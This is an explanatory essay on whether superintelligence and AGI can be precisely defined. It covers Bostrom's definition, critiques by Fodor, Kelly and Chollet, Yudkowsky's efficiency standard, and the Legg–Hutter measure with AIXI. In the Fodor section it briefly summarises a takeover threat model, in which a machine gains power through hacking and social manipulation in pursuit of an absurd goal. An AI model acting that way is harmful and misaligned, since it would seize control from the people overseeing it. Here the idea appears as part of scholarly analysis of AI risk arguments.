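# Is superintelligence a well-defined goal, and how far are today's language models from artificial general intelligence?

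## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what makes a goal well defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability that people have. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds people across almost all kinds of thinking, a definition close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. Neither term has a settled exact meaning, but several companies say they are building superintelligence, and some lawmakers want to ban it. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

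Critics of superintelligence as a goal make two claims. The first is that it has no precise specification, meaning no description exact enough for two people to agree whether a given system meets it. If that is right, a company aiming at superintelligence cannot know when it has succeeded, and a court enforcing a ban on superintelligence cannot tell when someone has broken it. The second claim is that nobody can get from large language models, the leading AI systems today, to superintelligence without first reaching AGI.

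### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which uses a very large number of adjustable values called weights to turn an input into an output. To train one, engineers feed it enormous amounts of text and have it predict the next fragment of each passage. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough training, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, so it can respond to a question by continuing the text with an answer. To make its answers useful, engineers train it further using scores from people or other models, and on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

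On its own, an LLM only produces text. It becomes an agent when programmers put it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. This loop can run for days, but the model's weights normally stay fixed, so what the agent learns is kept only in that input and in any notes it saves. A new employee doing the same job would keep getting better at it, and this difference is one reason some researchers doubt that LLMs amount to AGI.

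### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the label AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people at this alone might therefore set off the explosion without being ultraintelligent, and surpassing them at everything else would not be enough.

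John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, a 2023 paper on the field's history, describes how the field then drifted towards programs that solve one kind of problem at a time, with the programmer supplying most of the intelligence. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for the more general kind of system. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition in full. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge,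 and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's earlier use of the term. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. The book came out in 2005 and a conference series followed. In Huxiu's retelling, Gubrud joined an online discussion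 at about that time to say the term was his. He was a stranger to the group, and Legg remembered its response as, roughly, "who are you?"

Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a good name, because no real intelligence is fully general and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) lists four related meanings of the term: having roughly the general intelligence humans have, not being tied to a specific set of tasks, carrying what one has learned into very different contexts, and interpreting a task flexibly in light of the wider world. A machine could meet the second without meeting the first. Goertzel did not see this as a practical problem, since biologists study viruses and build synthetic organisms without a crisp definition of life. That is a fair reply for a research field, but it helps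 less when the term defines a goal or a legal offence, because someone then has to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

### Breadth and height

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do little else. AlphaFold, one of IBM's examples of narrow superhuman AI, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than any human scientist, but it cannot write a letter. An ordinary adult can do many kinds of task, most of them only moderately well. A superintelligence would have to do a wide range of tasks at a superhuman level.

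José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues formalized the distinction between generality and capability in 2021, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include it in their collection of definitions. Generality refers to how the tasks an agent can solve are distributed, and capability to the level of difficulty it reaches on average. An agent is fully general if it can solve all tasks up to the same level of difficulty, so a fully general system could still have low capability.

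Real systems are better at some tasks than others. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives two reasons why "human level" is a poor yardstick. People differ enormously in ability at any given task, so there is no single human level. And abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. Good had noticed the second point in 1965, giving machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. Goertzel concluded that by the time a machine matches people in every ability, it will be vastly superhuman in many of them, and therefore preferred "human-capable" to "human-level". By that standard, a system could outdo every human expert at mathematics and programming and still fall short of AGI because of one persistent weakness.

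The claim that the route to superintelligence passes through AGI can mean two things. One is a point of logic. A system that greatly exceeds people at almost all kinds of thinking also matches them at almost all kinds of thinking, so a superintelligence would also be an AGI. *Keep the Future Human* defines the terms in this order, with full AGI performing roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level and superintelligence lying beyond that. The other is a forecast that AGI will exist without superintelligence for long enough to notice. The logical point doesn't support this forecast, because a system might already be far above people at everything else by the time it matches them in its last weak area. The intermediate stage could then be very short or pass unrecognised.

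People also disagree about whether LLMs can reach even AGI. METR describes one camp that expects a few more years of scaling (more computing power, data and weights) to be enough, and another that expects to need fundamentally new methods. Goertzel was firmly in the second camp in 2023, arguing that LLMs are confined to the kinds of task that appear on the internet, a scope so wide that users mistake it for generality. Later evidence weakens the stronger versions of this argument. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematics problems, and released proofs that a computer can check step by step. Nobody had put those solutions on the internet, though a defender of Goertzel could still reply that theorem proving, as a kind of task, already appeared there.

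### Five questions to put to a definition

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected in 1976 that intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. A usable definition of superintelligence needs that and a little more. Five questions bring out what is missing:

1. **Which tasks count?** Gubrud's answer was industrial and military operations. Good's was all intellectual activities, with no list.
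2. **How are the tasks weighted?** If a system wins at tax law and loses at comforting the bereaved, someone has to decide what the total is. Most definitions leave this out.
3. **Compared with whom?** The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished AI at the level of an average human from "AI+", which beats the most intelligent human. Keep the Future Human sets superintelligence against the collective expertise of humanity, which is a much harder opponent.
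4. **By what margin?** Good wrote "far surpass". Chalmers suggested that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is a vivid picture, but it comes without a unit of distance.
5. **What test would show it?** Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. Anyone could judge the result, and it would leave most of intelligence untested.

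The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from how the survey phrased the questions, since wording can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The study also found that much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition, so better definitions would settle only part of the argument.

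### Chess, where "superhuman" is well defined

The rules of chess define a win without requiring anyone to judge whether the play was deep or beautiful. FIDE's *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*, the first article of the international chess federation's laws, sets the objective as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move.

A rating system then turns results into a measure of strength. Under the Elo system, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

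E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. For a lead of 700 points, −700/400 is −1.75, ten to that power is about 0.018, and E comes out at 1/1.018, or about 0.98. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 98 points. (FIDE itself works from a table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a close approximation to it.)

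"Superhuman at chess" could be defined as scoring as well, in a long match against the highest-rated human players, as someone rated 700 points above them would be expected to. This definition specifies the tasks (games under FIDE rules), their weights (equal), the comparison group (players who can be listed by name), the margin (700 points) and the test (the match). The margin is a choice, and FIDE (2023) acknowledges that the rating scale itself is arbitrary, but a 400-point margin would define a different goal just as clearly.

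A system can beat the best human player and still fall far short of the 700-point standard. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Under the formula, that score implies a rating lead of about 58 points, and six games are too few to estimate even that lead precisely.

Even here, the measurement has limits. Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who produced them, so a program's rating from games against other programs does not measure its lead over people. When a program's lead over a human opponent grows from 700 points to 800, its expected score rises only from 0.98 to 0.99, so matches against humans barely distinguish a very strong program from a much stronger one. Any test of superintelligence that relies on human opponents would have the same problem.

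### Writing good policy, where no rule fixes who wins

A system that is better than people at almost all kinds of thinking is presumably better at writing policy too. Suppose everyone accepts the same forecast for two drafts of a minimum-wage law. The first would raise pay for a million workers and put 20,000 others out of work. The second would raise pay for half as many and put no one out of work. The forecast doesn't determine which draft is better, because that depends on how one weighs higher pay against lost jobs. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AI policy, where a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. More intelligence would improve the forecasts but would not determine how to weigh the outcomes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the concept of intelligence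 itself depends on values, and they compare it to health and well-being because all three carry assumptions about what is desirable.

For policymaking, it is also unclear whether the task stops at drafting a law or includes getting a legislature to pass it. The comparison group could be a single minister, a ministry with thousands of staff, or an electorate, and identifying the best human policymakers requires the ranking that the test is supposed to produce. Votes measure popularity and growth figures measure only economic growth, so neither shows how much better one policymaker is than another. A test would be slow and its results hard to interpret, because a country can't repeat the same decade under different policies, whereas two chess programs can play a hundred games from the same starting position.

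Some parts of the job have clear answers. One could score a system on how accurately it predicts next year's unemployment or how few drafting errors its bills contain, and "superhuman" would then have a definite meaning. But these measures would only be stand-ins for good policy, and others could reject the choice of measures.

The critics overlook that a large enough lead can make up for a vague definition. If a system's policy drafts beat every rival's on wages, jobs, cost and public approval, people with different priorities could agree that it had won without agreeing on how to weight those measures. Such a lead may be rare in policy, though, because so many decisions take something from one group to give it to another.

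## Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and its critics

The definition most people quote comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a superintelligence as an intellect of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He called this definition tentative. In two provisos quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), he left open how the system works and whether it is conscious. He also allowed for domain-specific superintelligences, such as chess programs.

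### The five questions, phrase by phrase

The phrase "domains of interest" identifies the tasks only if we already know whose interest matters. An earlier version of the definition, reprinted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, mentioned scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Nobody has a scoring rule for wisdom, so it has the same problem as policymaking.

The phrase *virtually all* in Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, but how many depends on how the domains are divided. Google's AlphaZero program plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, which counts as three domains, or as one if all board games form a single domain. The phrase also doesn't weight domains by importance, so being bad at writing limericks counts as much as being bad at noticing one's own mistakes.

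The word *humans* in Bostrom's definition could mean average adults, the best specialist in each field, or everyone together. His earlier version specified "the best human brains". In a passage from his 2014 book, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), he imagines a machine rising from a human baseline to parity with all of humanity combined, and then to "strong superintelligence" far above that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses large organisations of people as the comparison. The choice matters a great deal because a system could greatly exceed average adults in most academic subjects while being no better than a decent student in each. The average adult knows little organic chemistry and no Latin, for example.

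Bostrom gives no unit or test for *greatly exceeds*, though he may not need one for his own purposes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely because his argument about when to build them doesn't depend on the exact threshold. That is a good reason in a paper about timing, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

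Today's AI already meets the definition in a few domains, if the comparison is with individuals. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Other systems translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But Genewein and colleagues treat human-level AGI as still to come and allow that many cognitive tasks may still require people. On any ordinary reading, no current system outdoes people in *virtually all* domains. Bostrom's wording is clear enough to settle that, but it will get harder to apply as the domains where people still do better become fewer.

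### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as a company or a scientific field does on a smaller scale. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo summarise it in *Quality superintelligence*.

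Speed is the easiest form to specify because it can be measured. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. By definition, this is only faster human thinking. It also wouldn't produce results a thousand times faster. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains by that factor and suggests that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, partly because their experiments would still take computing time.

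Collective superintelligence consists of many minds thinking together, and it may reduce to speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, presents the argument that a single mind that is fast enough can do each member's work in turn, without having to communicate. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but one mind could also try different approaches at different times. More people can't always substitute for speed. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people can also help surprisingly little. Garry Kasparov once won a single chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum.

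Bostrom explained the remaining form, quality, by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee with unlimited time presumably still wouldn't prove a theorem. But accumulated knowledge is easily mistaken for a better kind of mind. Yudkowsky points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew the relevant relation between temperature and pressure. The people who eventually worked it out had the same kind of brain, but there were more of them and they had more time.

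Showing that a system had superhuman quality would require showing that no number of humans, given any amount of time, could have produced the same result. No experiment can show this directly, and the reading-group notes acknowledge that it isn't obvious what multiplying quality by some factor would mean. Nobody therefore knows how to measure quality superintelligence, the only form that would offer more than faster or more numerous human thinking. Bostrom thought the distinction between forms mattered less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

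### Fodor: one word with three meanings

James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), argues that Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence depends on shifting between three meanings of "intelligence". One is breadth, the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. Another is quantity, a single number for general mental power. The last is planning, meaning skill at prediction and at choosing means to an end. His argument has four steps:

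1. Explosive self-improvement requires quantity, because a thing can grow in proportion to its own size only if it has a size.
2. The abilities a machine would need to take power, such as hacking, scientific research and social manipulation, require breadth.
3. A brilliant machine with an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, is plausible only if intelligence means planning. A machine with breadth could also reflect on its goals, and would probably abandon that one.
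4. No single meaning makes all these outcomes likely, so the case fails.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar argument using two meanings of intelligence, general and instrumental. They add that if both parts of the case use the same meaning, at least one part is false. In a reply, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) grants that their reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think about the danger.

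The claim about self-improvement is the weakest step. Bostrom's simplest case is a quantity *I* that grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which produces exponential growth. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a bundle of abilities, there is no *I* to put into the equation. A commenter on his post replied that an AI could improve several variables at once, and a little algebra supports the reply. Suppose a system has two abilities, *a* and *b*, and each drives the improvement of the other:

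d*a*/d*t* = *kb* and d*b*/d*t* = *ka*

Adding the equations gives d(*a* + *b*)/d*t* = *k*(*a* + *b*). The sum grows exponentially, and soon both abilities do too, although neither is "intelligence". Fodor may be right that real abilities don't reinforce each other like this, but that is an empirical question.

His claim about goals is also more doubtful than it looks, because someone who can reflect on a goal won't necessarily give it up. The same commenter observed that people with a deep understanding of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have wanted terrible things.

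The objection does little to show that superintelligence is a poorly defined goal, though. Fodor traces the breadth meaning to the page where Bostrom defines superintelligence. Bostrom uses the other meanings later, when he predicts what such a system would do, and a company could aim at breadth even if all those predictions were wrong.

### Kelly: intelligence has no single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly attacks the definition in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his site The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because there is no single scale on which to compare minds.

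The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, is willing to suppose that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that comparison needs a single scale. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is nonetheless better at it than Felten, because they beat him at every component. Some made-up scores show why this works, and where it stops working:

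| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| System A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| System B | 9 | 9 | 3 |

System A beats the person whatever weights we choose, because it scores higher on every skill. System B beats the person by 7 to 5 if the three skills count equally, but the person wins by 4.15 to 3.6 if planning counts for 90 per cent and the other two skills for 5 per cent each.

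Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" allows systems like B to qualify. The argument from dominance works for a system that beats people at everything, but once we allow an exception, we need weights again to decide whether it matters. Requiring "all" would avoid this problem, but it would disqualify a system for one obscure weakness. We would also still need a list of the dimensions. A commenter on Felten's post argued that we know the component skills of playing center field, but that it is far from clear that we know those of intelligence.

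Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of Kelly's objection. They argue that anyone can sort cognitive tasks into types, weight them and calculate a score, but someone else can build an equally plausible scoring model that gives a very different result. This is true, but they also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The arbitrary choice of scale doesn't matter for some comparisons, because nearly every scale gives the same result. Many vague words work this way. For example, a woman who is 2.1 metres in height is tall even though "tall" has no exact threshold.

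Kelly also predicts that no single entity will ever do everything better than humans do. Engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, and two centuries after the industrial revolution no machine beats an average person at every physical task. The prediction is weaker for software, because surrounding software can let a model pass arithmetic to a calculator and chess positions to a chess program. Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence works, so the model and its tools would together count as one system. Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel share Kelly's doubt, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. If they are right, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may be unreachable, though it would still be a meaningful goal.

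### Chollet: intelligence needs a world and a culture

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky's reply quotes the essay at length. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and Chollet infers that intelligence exists only relative to particular problems. He also argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, that children who grow up without human culture don't acquire language later, and that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, mathematics and tools. He concludes that making a brain more powerful can't by itself make it arbitrarily more intelligent.

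The theorem is true, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to find. Yudkowsky illustrates this with methods for predicting a coin. One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which, after *M* heads and *N* tails, estimates the probability of heads as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. The fixed method, which always predicts 73 per cent, is unbeatable if that is the coin's true bias and useless for most other coins. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other bias. A person can also learn the order of the flips. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads each time, while a person predicts every flip. None of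 these predictors beats chance in a patternless world, but we can still rank them by how many kinds of pattern they can learn. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is a formula based on this idea.

Chollet's argument about culture is the stronger part of his case. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days without any human games and far surpassed every human player. This shows that a system doesn't always need human culture to outperform humans. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself, while nobody can learn medicine that way. Kelly makes the same point about ageing, which no one will understand just by reading the existing literature and thinking harder, because the missing data has to come from experiments. LLMs, however, do get a culture from their training text.

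If human ability depends on tools, a fair comparison has to specify the tools. "The cognitive performance of humans" could mean the performance of a chemist with a pencil, with a laboratory, or with a laboratory and an AI model. In the last case, the comparison group improves whenever the models do. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which tools the humans have, and neither do most later ones.

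Chollet has since put his view differently, saying that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper limit and that raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower (quoted in Towell, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*). His 2019 measure of intelligence takes a similar approach, since it concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If people are already fairly close to the limit, no system could *greatly* exceed them in intelligence as Chollet defines it. But a system could still greatly exceed their performance by being faster and remembering more, and Bostrom's definition concerns performance.

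### A sharper standard: efficiency

Yudkowsky has proposed a standard, efficiency, that avoids many of these problems. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. A system that is efficient in both ways, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, is almost surely superintelligent.

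Efficient systems can be wrong. No superintelligence would know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star. But if we could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, it could have worked that out too and corrected the estimate. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month.

Suppose a system estimates the cost of four building projects, in millions. A critic thinks it always guesses too low and, before any work begins, publishes rival estimates that are 10 per cent higher. Here are two ways the costs might turn out:

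| Project | System | Critic | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | 110 | 112 | 88 |
| Tunnel | 200 | 220 | 218 | 212 |
| School | 50 | 55 | 56 | 45 |
| Clinic | 80 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| System's average error | | | 10.75 | 8.5 |
| Critic's average error | | | 1.5 | 10.75 |

In outcome 1 the critic has found a predictable error, and if the pattern continued over many more projects, the system would not be efficient. In outcome 2 the system is wrong about every project, but the critic's correction makes the errors worse, so this outcome doesn't show that the system is inefficient.

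Strategies are easier to check when a goal has a score. If a system must find the shortest delivery route through twenty towns and picks one of 840 kilometres, anyone who finds a route of 825 kilometres has shown that the system isn't instrumentally efficient.

A full test would be an open challenge to everyone, in every domain, with prizes large enough to attract the best people. Challengers would have to register their corrections before the results came in, and then repeat their success on new cases to rule out luck. If a thousand people guessed at random whether each of ten estimates was too high or too low, about one would get all ten right. The organisers would also have to fix the system's goal beforehand, or its defenders could excuse any bad decision by saying that it had a different goal. Even then, only a failure would be conclusive, because someone might find a better strategy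 next year.

This standard leaves fewer of the five questions open than Bostrom's does. It compares the system with all of humanity and requires no margin. It also requires no weights, because one reliable improvement in any domain is enough to fail the system. However, the tasks are still "all domains", and the test would be impractical in many of them, including policymaking.

Efficiency is also a different goal from greatly exceeding human performance. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player is efficient, but any careful adult can draw with it every time. A chess program can easily beat every grandmaster without being efficient, if it occasionally plays a move that a grandmaster could improve on.

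In the comments on Arbital, one reader objected that very little depends on reaching this threshold. An AI could be enormously valuable or dangerous even if people could still correct some of its mistakes, so efficiency is sufficient for most of what matters about superintelligence but hardly ever necessary. The reply was that efficiency separates superintelligences from much weaker things that people compare them to, such as corporations. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes investors had been able to see for years, so companies are not efficient. Both points seem right. Efficiency would give an AI developer a much clearer goal, but the developer could build something that transformed the world long before reaching it.

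## A formula for intelligence: the Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to define intelligence exactly is a formula published by Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they reduced definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then replaced each part of that phrase with mathematics. The formula specifies the tasks and their weights, which Bostrom's definition leaves to the reader's judgement.

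### How the formula works

The intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing none or always two earns 25 cents. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and switch its guess. Chess fits the same framework, with a reward for winning.

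V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid setting one cutoff for all environments by admitting only those whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

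K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits have no pattern, so any program that prints them has to be about as long as they are. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, from 1/2 at one bit to 1/4 at two and 1/8 at three.

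The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter consider Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test only because its rule is simpler.

Suppose there were just three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simplest and 0.2 in each of the others. Agent B earns 0.2 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others.

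A: ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.2 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.525

B: ½ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.9 = 0.4375

A scores higher, although B does better in two environments out of three.

Specialized systems score very low on this measure. If the shortest program for a chess environment were 300 bits long, chess would have a weight of 2^(−300), less than one part in 10^90. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That ranking fits the idea of general intelligence, even though Deep Blue was far more impressive.

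### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described a perfect agent, called AIXI, and he and Legg derived their measure from it. AIXI works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation best.
3. For each possible plan, it averages the rewards that the hypotheses predict, using the current weights.
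4. It takes the first action of the best plan and goes back to step 2.

Legg and Hutter use a story to show the strengths and limits of this kind of reasoning. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, the hypothesis that "yes" always pays fits the evidence as well as the hypothesis that "yes" pays until round 13, when the questioner shoots you. If the second takes 20 more bits to write as a program, AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first and answers yes. That answer is fatal in the story, but Legg and Hutter still count it as the intelligent one because they judge a decision by whether it can be expected to succeed given the evidence.

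AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum that defines Υ. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical model of a "super intelligent agent". But nobody can build it, because nobody can compute K. To be sure a program is the shortest one for its job, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

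### The score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to environments built from logical rules.

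Another reference machine could therefore swap the complexities of the 1-bit and 3-bit environments in the three-environment example. The agents behave as before, but A's score falls to 0.2625 and B's rises to 0.70, so B now ranks as the more intelligent agent.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and had a partial answer. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In the example, no complexity changed by more than two bits, but two bits can multiply a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

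Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can bring even AIXI's score close to zero. They define an environment where AIXI's first action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

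Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it very nearly the highest possible score. The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from some chosen behaviour leads to hell. AIXI then sticks to that behaviour as long as it expects tolerable rewards, so it never tries the alternatives that would show the belief to be false.

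Prediction alone doesn't have this problem. A weather forecaster finds out what the weather was regardless of the forecast, so bad starting assumptions cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Making it explore more can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This improves the agent, but the measure still depends just as much on the reference machine.

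A defender of the measure can fairly reply that these reference machines are contrived, since no ordinary programming language has a hell built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find out by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones. He asked which machines would turn up most often in the long run, and found that no stable frequencies exist. One could instead count a machine as natural if short programs can translate between it and some standard machine, but someone would first have to choose the standard.

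Researchers could also agree on one simple reference machine, as FIDE agreed on a rating scale for chess, and Υ would then have an exact meaning. But a different machine can change which system ranks higher, whereas doubling every chess rating would leave the players in the same order. A company whose system came second could therefore reasonably object to the choice of machine.

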